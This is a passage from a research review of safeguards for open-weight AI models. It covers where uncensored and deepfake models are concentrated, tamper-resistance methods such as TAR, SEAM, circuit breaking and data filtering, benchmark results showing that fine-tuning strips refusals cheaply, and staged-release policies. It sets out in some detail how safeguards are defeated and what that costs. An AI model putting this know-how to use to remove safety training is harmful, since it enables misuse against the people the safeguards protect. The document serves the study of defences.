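Models are far more concentrated by host than by uploader. Civitai had 45% of the models in the *Monet* census, the archive had 35% and Hugging Face had under 3%. Everything in the archive came from other hosts, most often Civitai, and about 73% of the models in the census were either on Civitai or listed it as a source. On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, 98.7% of the sexual models that users shared came through one archive of deleted models. Civitai's stricter rules in 2025 prompted people to move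 models elsewhere, so its share is likely to fall, but the archives show that the copies can end up just as concentrated.

The audits of text models provide a comparison, although they measured models and not finished output:

| | Uncensored text models | Image models and deepfakes | Video deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading family | Qwen and Llama, about 30% each | Stable Diffusion, 86% of models and 42% of deepfakes | Wan, 67% |
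| HHI by family | About 0.2 | 0.75 for models, 0.20 to 0.26 for deepfakes | 0.45 to 0.47 |
| HHI by maker | About 0.01 | At most 0.028 | Unknown |

The deepfake figures are ranges because Cui and colleagues do not report every family's share in their text. Video misuse is clearly more concentrated by family than text misuse. Whether image misuse is also more concentrated than text misuse depends on the measure, and the two are about equal when actual deepfakes are counted. Wan's lead in video is also probably due largely to its popularity, given its ratio of 1.04 on Civitai.

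Individual checkpoints seem to matter more for images than for text. No text checkpoint is likely to account for as much as 20% of uncensored models. SDXL and its descendants, however, produced roughly a quarter of the deepfake images on the board, and most of that line probably goes back to one release. A safeguard could have affected a substantial share of the images, but only if it had been in that release in 2023.

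Among the points where interventions are possible today, the supply of image models is most concentrated at hosts and archives. It is unknown whether it is more concentrated there than the supply of text models, because all three text audits counted only models on Hugging Face.

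## Experiments on models built to resist modification

A safeguard built into a popular model could affect every model derived from it, but only if the safeguard survives later changes to the weights. Separate filters offer little protection because anyone who runs the model can switch them off, so researchers have tried to build the protection into the weights.

Some of this work tries to make a model's refusals hard to remove. Most chat models have learned a good deal that their developers don't want them to explain, so the developers train them to refuse. Once someone removes the refusals, the knowledge is available to anyone. Other work tries to remove the knowledge itself, so that an attacker would have to teach the model the harmful material from scratch.

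### How researchers measure resistance

The usual measure is the number of fine-tuning steps before the harmful behaviour returns. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training program adjusts the weights slightly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define a model's recovery time as:

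τ(θ, A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

θ is the released weights, A is one way of modifying them, and θₜ is the weights after t steps. L is the model's average error on the harmful task, and ε is the error at which the ability counts as recovered. E averages over the randomness in training. A model's true resistance is its shortest recovery time across all the modifications an attacker could use.

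Researchers can try only some of the possible modifications. They can prove that a safeguard fails within 500 steps, but not that it lasts that long, because an untried modification may remove it sooner.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that papers on new defences often describe resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers test defences added after the main training, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. Some of the gap comes from the different units, since 300 steps with 16 examples each use 4,800 examples. The rest is probably because outside researchers try harder to break a defence than its inventors did.

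### Training against a simulated attacker

The best-known early method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. TAR repeatedly simulates a short harmful fine-tuning run, checks how harmful the model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same run would achieve less. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, set out the objective. With the simulated run written out, it has an inner and an outer part:

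Inner: φ₀ = θ, then φₖ₊₁ = φₖ − α∇L_harm(φₖ) for K steps

Outer: choose θ to minimise E[L_TR(φ_K)] + λL_retain(θ)

The inner part simulates an attack, starting from the current weights θ and taking K steps of size α towards harmful answers, ending at φ_K. In the outer part, L_TR is high if the attacked model is more likely to give harmful answers than refusals, and E averages over several kinds of simulated attack. L_retain penalises any loss of ordinary ability. It combines the model's error on harmless text with a measure of how far its internal activity has moved from the original model's. The number λ sets how much this penalty counts.

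The weakness is that the defender has to choose the simulated attacks in advance and keep them short. Kuo and colleagues used 4 to 16 inner steps when they trained their own TAR models, while a real attacker can take thousands.

SEAM, a related method from 2025, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful training, which is the direction that increases the harmful-task error fastest, and g_b the gradient for ordinary tasks. A small harmful training step of size η changes the error on ordinary tasks, L_b, as follows:

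L_b(θ − ηg_h) ≈ L_b(θ) − η(g_h · g_b)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, harmful training also improves the model at ordinary tasks. SEAM therefore adds the cosine similarity of the gradients to the training loss, which pushes them in opposite directions. The last term then becomes positive, so every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. But the approximation holds only close to the released weights, and the gradients can change direction as training continues.

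Kuo and colleagues found that both TAR and SEAM also fail against modifications simpler than the fine-tuning they were designed to resist.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning methods try to erase a subject from a finished model. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger ones, does this by scrambling the model's internal activity on that subject. In simplified form, its training loss is:

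L = ‖h_θ(b) − h_θ₀(b)‖ + max(0, cos(h_θ(d), h_θ₀(d)))

Here h is the model's internal activity, θ₀ is the original model, b is harmless text and d is text on the dangerous subject. The left-hand term keeps the activity on harmless text unchanged. The other term is smallest when the activity on dangerous text no longer resembles the original model's.

Models tend to regain unlearned knowledge quickly when they are fine-tuned. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. A likely reason is that unlearning leaves much of the knowledge in the weights and mostly blocks the model's access to it, so fine-tuning only has to restore that access.

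Fine-tuning can also restore what an image model has unlearned. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a model that had unlearned Van Gogh's style could produce it again after fine-tuning on unrelated pictures. The style stayed erased when a hardening method restricted the directions in which fine-tuning could move the weights. This could help prevent accidental revival, but it may not stop a determined attacker, who controls the fine-tuning and can remove any restriction that isn't part of the weights.

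### Testing defences under the same conditions

Until recently it was hard to say which defence was best, because each team used its own tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that the developers of four well-known defences had evaluated them using largely different measures.

*TamperBench* instead applied the same nine modifications to 21 language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had already added a defence, such as TAR or circuit breaking. Two of the modifications were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, and six were types of harmful fine-tuning. The ninth altered the model's internal activity while it was running, without changing its weights. A search program tried 40 combinations of training settings for each model and modification, about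 7,560 runs in total.

After each run, an automated judge scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The researchers also gave the model 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They then reported the worst case:

H = the largest S(a, s) for which U(a, s) ≥ 0.9U₀

S is the harmfulness score after modification a with settings s, and U₀ and U are the MMLU-Pro scores before and after the modification. Without the limit on lost ability, some of the highest harmfulness scores came from models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. In one case, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to any request but lack the ability to help much.

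All 21 models reached a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. One variety of harmful fine-tuning did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84, but plain harmful fine-tuning also averaged more than 0.8. A defence that stopped only the most damaging variety would therefore make little difference. Two larger models were no more resistant in a smaller test, with scores of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

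Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had similar average scores across the malicious modifications, between 0.82 and 0.85 for every model family. If Llama is over-represented among uncensored models, this makes weak safeguards a less likely explanation.

The defences made little difference. The published TAR model scored 0.12 lower than the undefended model in the worst case, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was only about 0.18, against the undefended model's 0.45. Few developers would release a model that has lost so much ability. The published model with CRL, a later form of circuit breaking, kept its ability but scored 0.87 in the worst case, against 0.88 with no defence.

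Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. These are the results after malicious modification:

| Defence | Average harmfulness | Cost or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B | – |
| TAR | 0.79, against 0.85 undefended, on Llama 3 8B Instruct | No effect on the other two models |
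| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still at least 0.70 on the Llama models | MMLU-Pro fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 |

SDD belongs to the same group as SEAM, since it is meant to make a model degrade under harmful fine-tuning.

Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tried an attack limited to 64 steps in which only 2% of the data was harmful. After they tuned Booster for this attack, it cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every tuned version still scored at least 0.82. Present defences may therefore help when a little harmful material gets into a legitimate company's training data, but they don't stop someone who sets out to remove a model's refusals.

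The scores probably overstate the danger somewhat. Choosing the best of 40 runs by the same score that is then reported favours lucky results, although a real attacker could also make several attempts. The judge also can't verify whether harmful instructions would work. Neither problem seems large enough to make the defences look effective, because most of the defended models scored very close to the undefended ones.

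Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of harmful fine-tuning tests before releasing it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such tests necessary. It also notes that current safeguards typically fail across the range of possible modifications, including fine-tuning, merging and quantization.

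### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

*TamperBench* tested only defences that protect refusals. Data filtering instead removes a subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. In the main controlled study, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in the filtering, which makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of two commercial releases.

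The filter was designed to remove text related to biological weapons. A program first checked each document against a list of technical terms, and about 91% of documents passed without further review. A small language model then classified the rest to determine which to remove. This second stage used about 0.83% as much computing as training the main model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged by the term list, which was more than 8% of the total, much of it harmless biology.

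The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions on fairly harmless topics close to the dangerous ones. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model didn't see the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities did not visibly decline.

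The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about these biological topics, more than ten times as much as the circuit-breaking models did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the result as a reason to develop filtering further.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt. The researchers point out that someone who already has the right document may not need the model. But a model might help a novice find and combine documents. Casper and colleagues say that nobody has directly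 tested whether a large model ignorant of a subject is worse at this on complex tasks.

Filtering is also better at limiting what a model knows than how it behaves. It has not reliably made models resist producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests, probably because a model needs little specialised knowledge to do either. Filtering would therefore do little about uncensored chatbots whose users want sexual role-play or insults. Harmful knowledge can be hard to separate from useful knowledge, as in computer security. Developers have filtered images too, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2, but the experiments in *Deep Ignorance* covered only text.

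The results also may not apply to leading models. Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 65 times as many as the models in these experiments. At that scale, a filter that misses the same small fraction of dangerous documents would let through many more of them. Casper and colleagues also cite a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss.

### A challenge to the filtering result

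In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues retested the strictly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They found that a cheap change, which left a model's answers the same, could make it relearn much faster or more slowly. These are averages over three runs of 293 steps each:

| Model | Accuracy on training material | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
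| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after the change | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The change removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the training material and more than half of it on held-out questions. Applying the opposite change to the unfiltered model made it relearn more slowly than the ordinary filtered model.

The paper also uses a simple example to show why removing information can't guarantee slow recovery. Suppose that x is always 1 or −1, the harmful task is to output x, and the model outputs ax. A developer releases the model with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and holds no information about the right answer. The error is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. A single training step of size 1 therefore moves a to 1, and the model then answers perfectly.

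Rosati and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* was an artifact of how the models stored their weights. It stopped after 293 steps, whereas the original tests ran for up to 10,000, and the changed model was still 6 points behind on held-out questions. With only three runs, that difference is uncertain. Later in the paper, they limit the claim to these runs and accept that filtering can still be useful. The experiment does show that a tenfold advantage against one set of attacks may be much smaller against another. The longer tests need repeating before anyone relies on the original figure.

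### What a successful modification costs

Step counts are hard to interpret without prices. The fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours for roughly 10,000 steps. If renting one processor costs $4 an hour (an assumed price), then:

cost of computing = 34 × $4 = $136

Each step costs about 1.4 cents, so a safeguard that lasts 300 steps costs an attacker about $4 to defeat. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps, so defeating them would cost more than $136, but even 100,000 steps would cost only $1,360. Larger models cost more per step, roughly in proportion to their size.

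Training data may cost an attacker much more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they estimate that good training data on a dangerous subject could cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $20,000 for data and $136 for computing, the data would account for more than 99% of the total. Filtering may therefore help most by forcing an attacker to find expert material, and the number of training steps doesn't measure that difficulty. Removing refusals needs far less data, since the model already has the knowledge.

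Only the person who makes the modification pays these costs. Everyone else can download the result if it is published, as the thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face show. If one person spends $20,136 and 10,000 others use the model, the average cost is about $2 each, compared with $20,136 if the model stays private. The safeguard is equally strong in both cases, so the average doesn't measure how well it works. A more useful measure is what the modification would cost the most capable person willing to publish it.

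The number of willing publishers is large. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had made uncensored models. Suppose that all of them tried to modify one new model and that its safeguard stopped each of them independently with probability q. The chance that at least one would succeed is:

P = 1 − q¹⁰⁵⁵

| Share of modifiers stopped (q) | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 99% | More than 99.99% |
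| 99.9% | 65% |
| 99.99% | 10% |

A safeguard that stops 99% of modifiers would do very well in laboratory tests but would almost certainly fail after the model's public release. Modifiers' real chances of success aren't independent, because they copy one another's methods and may all be stuck on the same obstacle, and not all of them would try the same model. But the calculation shows why stopping most modifiers is worth much less than it sounds.

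The effort required of each attacker matters more when attackers have reasons not to share their modified models. Someone planning a biological attack may not want to publish a model made for it. A person who trains an adapter to reproduce a classmate's likeness may also keep it private, so a safeguard that made every such adapter harder to train could protect some victims. The safeguard would stop working, however, once someone published a version of the base model without it.

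A safeguard can also be useful if it only delays modification. Hugging Face found that users' attention to a new model lasts about six weeks on average, so a safeguard that held for several months might outlast most of that interest. None of these experiments measured how long real modifiers take to overcome a safeguard.

### Ordinary fine-tuning and repairs to derivatives

Most people who fine-tune a model don't want to make it harmful, but they can weaken its safeguards by accident. After fine-tuning on harmless data in *TamperBench*, Llama 3 8B Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35, and the version with CRL scored 0.26. These figures come from the most harmful fine-tuning settings found in each search, so a typical user would probably do less damage.

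Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not bring back the biology that filtering had kept out of the *Deep Ignorance* models, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This is a real advantage for filtering, even if it turns out to resist deliberate attack less well than it first seemed to, because people who modify a model for purposes unrelated to biology won't restore that knowledge by accident.

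*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested public derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 12,538 prompts from 15 tests of harmful compliance, help with cyberattacks, unnecessary refusals and general ability. The Llama derivatives scored 4.9 points lower than the official instruction-following model on harmful compliance and 4.2 points lower on average across all four areas.

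Those averages make fine-tuning look worse than it was. The group of eight included Meta's original base model, which had not been through the official model's later training and scored 17.5 points lower on harmful compliance. Without it, the average loss falls from 4.9 points to 3.1. Results for individual derivatives ranged from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2. One model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points, so the tests may not be very sensitive to that kind of change.

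Han and Takahashi then tried to repair the derivatives without retraining them. They compared the official model's internal activity on different kinds of prompt to find a direction associated with safe behaviour, then turned that direction into a small adapter that fits any derivative of the same base model. On the Llama group, the adapter recovered about 55% of the average loss across the four areas. It raised the harmful-compliance score by 8.5 points, more than the derivatives had lost. Unnecessary refusals and general ability changed little.

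The adapter worked less well on Qwen. It recovered about 36% of the average loss, and the trade-off between safer answers and usefulness was sharper. The main problem with the Qwen derivatives was that they refused too many harmless requests; they had not become less safe on average.

A patch like this could help a company that wants to use someone else's fine-tune but can't repeat the original safety training. A host or large repackager could also offer patched copies, and a single adapter would serve many derivatives of the same base. But the adapter is as easy to remove as to add, and Han and Takahashi do not claim that it resists deliberate attack. The patch can repair accidental damage for people who want a safe model, but people who choose an uncensored model have no reason to install it.

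## Comparisons between releases: filtered, staged, gated and leaked models

Comparisons between real releases can show something that laboratory tests can't, which is whether people who dislike a safeguarded model simply use another one.

### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Between August and October 2022, Stability AI released the 1.x line of Stable Diffusion, which it had trained on loosely curated web images that included a good deal of pornography. For version 2.0, which came out that November, the company used an automatic filter to remove adult images from the training data. SDXL followed in July 2023, and its technical report gave no details about sexual content in the data. Kamachee and colleagues counted the models on Civitai from each line that had a tag for sexual content, and compared them with the line's other models:

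| Line | Sexual models | Sexual models per other model | Other models (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 75,700 |
| 2.x (filtered) | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 27,600 |

Image searches showed a similar pattern. Three explicit search terms returned 128 results for the 2.x line, at least 179,345 for 1.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL.

The gap between 1.x and 2.x has two parts, one for how many models people built on each line and one for how many of those were sexual:

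37,075 / 186 ≈ (75,700 / 930) × (0.49 / 0.20)

199 ≈ 81 × 2.45

The 1.x line had 199 times as many sexual models as the 2.x line, but it also had 81 times as many non-sexual models. Most of the gap therefore comes from how little people used 2.x overall.

The filter may still be the main cause. Sexual use fell with the filtered release and rose again with the next one, which a steady trend in taste would not explain. Some users also said they left because of the filter. One Reddit post quoted by Kamachee and colleagues described version 2.0 as "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". If the people who wanted sexual images were also among the most active makers of adapters and tools, their departure would have made 2.x less attractive to everyone else, and the filter could account for much of the factor of 81 as well as the 2.45.

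Another possible explanation is that Stability AI also replaced the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers that guide the image. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 use OpenAI's encoder, while 2.0 and 2.1 use an open-source replication, according to *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023). Another Reddit user complained that 2.0 was poor for celebrities and artists as well as for sexual content. A new encoder could cause the trouble with artists' styles, which a filter for adult images would not obviously do.

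Weaker image quality is a less convincing explanation, at least for quality in general. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found in *Image-Perfect Imperfections* that each generation's pictures were closer to real images than the previous generation's. Habit probably played some part. DreamBooth, which teaches a model a person's appearance from three to five photographs, came out in September 2022, and hobbyists built their early tools and adapters around 1.x. But SDXL overcame the same obstacle, perhaps because it was much larger. Its image-forming network has 2.6 billion parameters, about three times as many as in 1.5 or 2.1.

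The filtered models could still produce sexual images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) reports that on prompts likely to produce sexual content, the probability of an inappropriate image was 0.35 for version 1.4 and 0.29 for version 2.0, a small difference compared with the 199-fold gap in derivatives. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) also reports that version 2.0 could generate nudity.

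Wu and colleagues gave 1,334 risky prompts, most of them sexual, to three versions of Stable Diffusion and generated ten images per prompt from each. An automatic checker flagged 20.9% of the images from version 1.5 as unsafe, 14.4% from 2.1 and 11.3% from SDXL. SDXL had the lowest rate as released but the highest proportion of sexual derivatives, so a model's behavior before modification seems to be a poor guide to what people will build from it.

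How much the filter mattered depends partly on whether Stability AI also filtered SDXL's training data. Wu and colleagues suspect that it did, which would mean that filtering alone did not keep modifiers away. Kamachee and colleagues infer the opposite from SDXL's popularity for sexual content, and suggest that the company gave up filtering after the backlash against 2.0. Both are guesses, because the data is undisclosed, and Kamachee and colleagues infer the cause from the outcome.

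In December 2022, Stability AI made version 2.1 by training 2.0 further with a much more lenient filter. The count of 186 covers the whole 2.x line, so hardly anyone came back. The looser filter may still have been too strict for these users, 2.0 may already have ruined the line's reputation, or the new encoder may have been to blame. Filtering probably contributed a good deal to the drop, though these data can't show how much.

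### People kept using the older model

Low misuse of the 2.x line did not mean less misuse overall, because 1.x remained available. Of the 56,276 sexual models in the three lines, only 0.3% belong to 2.x. In the year to August 2025, nearly three years after version 1.5 came out, the two popular re-uploads that Longpre and colleagues found had 2.4% and 1.1% of Hugging Face downloads of new entries, more together than the leading entry, DeepSeek-R1. (Some of these downloads may have been automatic.)

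The substitution term in the formula for an intervention's impact was therefore close to 1. At most, the filter denied some people a better model for about eight months, until SDXL came out.

The same filter might have been much more effective in August 2022, before an unfiltered version existed. Kamachee and colleagues argue that the first widely available models shape the tools and habits that follow, and the long use of version 1.5 supports their argument. No one can know whether another developer would soon have released an unfiltered model anyway.

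### Wan and the limits of reported filtering

Alibaba also reported filtering the data for its Wan 2.x video models, which nevertheless became the leading source of sexual deepfake videos. In a single sentence of its Wan 2.1 report, the company stated that it scored all its training data for sexual content and filtered out inappropriate material. It gave no threshold and no figure for how much it removed, and it did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details. The filter could have removed only the most extreme images or nearly all nudity.

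Across the ten video families in the same study, developers' statements about filtering predict misuse poorly. Besides Wan's developer, only CogVideoX's mentioned filtering, in an email. CogVideoX was under-represented in sexual content, with ratios of 0.08 on Reddit forums and 0.85 in model listings. But Mochi 1 had a ratio of 0.05 in both places, although its developer reported no safeguards. Wan's popularity and its users' tools may matter more than its filter, but a weak filter would also explain Wan's result. Telling these explanations apart would require testing how easily the model learns to produce sexual content after fine-tuning, and none of the ten developers reported such a test.

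### The steps of a staged release

Filtering changes the model, while staging changes who can use it and when. A developer can give access in five steps, though few use them all:

| Step | Who has access | What the developer can learn | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Staff | Whether the model has dangers they know to look for | Everything |
| Limited access | Chosen outside testers or customers | Problems that staff missed | Access, by ending the trial |
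| Hosted access | Anyone with an account | How people use and misuse the model at scale | Access, by blocking users or withdrawing the model |
| Gated download | People who accept terms or win approval | Who asked for the weights | Future downloads only |
| Open weights | Anyone | What people publish or report | Nothing about existing copies |

Developers lose control of a gated model once it is downloaded, because each approved user gets a full copy of the weights. Hosted fine-tuning avoids this by letting customers adapt the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can see what they train it to do.

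A small trial is unlikely to reveal rare misuse. If one user in 10,000 would attempt something harmful, a trial with 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including an attempt, while a hosted service with 30,000 users has a 95% chance. Vetted testers are also less likely than the public to misuse a model, so a developer has to ask them to look for particular harms. Stability AI held a beta test before it released Stable Diffusion 1.0, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report that testers checked whether people could use it for NCII.

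DALL-E 2 is an example of the control that hosting gives a developer. OpenAI released the image generator in April 2022, four months before Stable Diffusion, and kept it on its own servers. It blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, suspended users who broke the rules and updated its safeguards as problems appeared. Researchers still got the model to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII on a large scale. OpenAI had also filtered the training data, so any reduction in misuse may not be due to hosting alone.

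Hosting doesn't help much if the company doesn't use its control, as the mass production of sexualised images with xAI's hosted Grok model showed.

### GPT-2, LLaMA and copies without a gate

OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest of four versions in February and ending with the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November. The company used the time to look for misuse and reported no strong evidence of any. This is weak evidence that staging reduced misuse, because no similar model was released all at once for comparison, and GPT-2 may not have been very useful to criminals. The delay also did not keep the technology private, because Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own version of the full-sized model in August.

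Meta gated its first LLaMA models in February 2023, offering the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about a week, someone leaked the weights through a public file-sharing link, and Meta could not recall the copies. The calculation for rare misuse also applies to leaks from gated releases. If each of 1,000 recipients has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. Careful vetting can lower each recipient's chance of leaking the weights, but every added recipient raises the overall chance of a leak.

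Many current gates only require people to fill in a form. Meta makes people accept its terms before they download Llama 3.2 from its Hugging Face pages, but another account offers a compressed copy of the one-billion-parameter version without that requirement. In the one-year count by Longpre and colleagues, this copy had 1.0% of downloads and ranked sixth among individual models, while none of Meta's own pages was in the top ten.

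Most people who downloaded the copy probably did so for its convenient format, not to avoid the form. The figure shows that a gate on the original page misses many users, but not whether gates deter misuse. Longpre and colleagues also recorded access restrictions in their data, so researchers could at least compare how quickly gated and ungated models spread.

### OpenAI's tests before gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in 2025 after postponing it twice. In June it cited an unexpected technical breakthrough, according to ActuIA. On 11 July, a few days before the new launch date, chief executive Sam Altman announced another delay for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Altman wrote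 in the announcement, quoted by Gizmodo. The model came out on 5 August (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025), so the second delay lasted about three weeks.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the main tests. They tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Extra training nearly eliminated its refusals of unsafe requests without harming its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

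The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On separate tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web access. The cybersecurity training made little difference. Without hints, every model failed all the simulated network attacks.

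OpenAI reported in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that its internal safety group had reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level. The company also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's score on most biology tests.

The tests also provide some evidence on filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict, judging by a comparison with o4-mini, whose data had no such reduction. This doesn't conflict with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, because they tested near-complete removal, which is a much stronger intervention.

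Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same harmful training or tools they gave gpt-oss, so they probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added. But their training sets were small, and they did not try to teach the model the biological material that OpenAI had removed, so a determined attacker might get further than they did.

METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement but was not asked to judge whether OpenAI should release the model. It made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them, while METR counted eight. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published which results would put a model at the High level. OpenAI told METR it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but did not share them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close gpt-oss came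 to those thresholds, or whether any realistic result would have stopped the release.

### Releases delayed or withheld in 2026

Several developers held back weights in 2026, usually without giving a safety reason. In September, Meta would not say whether it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not announced a decision on its stronger Muse Wonder model in October either. Three days after that report, Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*).

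Mistral and the American company Reflection both announced models that October before their weights were available. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, describes this as competition in which Meta released its weights first. A gap between announcement and release is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a developer staged the release for safety.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, makes a fuller case for staging. It proposes widening access only as evidence supports it, through monitored hosting, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders. It also argues that a model too risky to open today may become safe to open once defences improve. Before releasing the weights of its Inkling models, the company ran internal tests, gave four outside organisations early access and studied what harmful fine-tuning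 could achieve. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that could lead it to withhold weights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three tiers, which the company applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

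- L1 models are less capable in the area than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may release their weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but not the best closed ones. They need further risk analysis, safeguards and approval from a new ethics committee.
- L3 models match or exceed the best closed models. DeepSeek will release their weights only if it finds a sufficient safety margin, puts its reasons in writing and gets the committee's approval.

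DeepSeek will test models without its hosted service's safeguards before releasing their weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). These test conditions are closer to how someone who downloads a model could use it. The policy is too new to have a track record, and DeepSeek's own staff will decide most cases, although a committee may invite outside experts.

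Wallace and colleagues point out a weakness in their own approach, which compares each new model with those already available. Suppose every new open-weight model scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability. Each release looks like a small step, but ten of them add 30 points. Under DeepSeek's tiers, a rival's release also raises the threshold for L2, so a model that needed committee approval one month might not need it the next. A fixed limit on dangerous ability avoids this problem, but competitors may still release models similar to those that a developer withholds to stay within the limit.

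### What staging has shown

The benefit of delaying a release depends on how soon other developers release comparable open-weight models. According to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. A developer that kept a leading model's weights private could expect other open-weight models to catch up in about that time. A developer with a small lead over other open-weight models would gain less time. Two of the strongest Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came out only 33 days apart.

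Delaying a model's release by a few months could be valuable in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws, and the fixes remain after the model comes out. People have no comparable way to protect photographs of themselves that are already online, so for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), a delay mostly postpones the harm unless the developer uses it to change the model.

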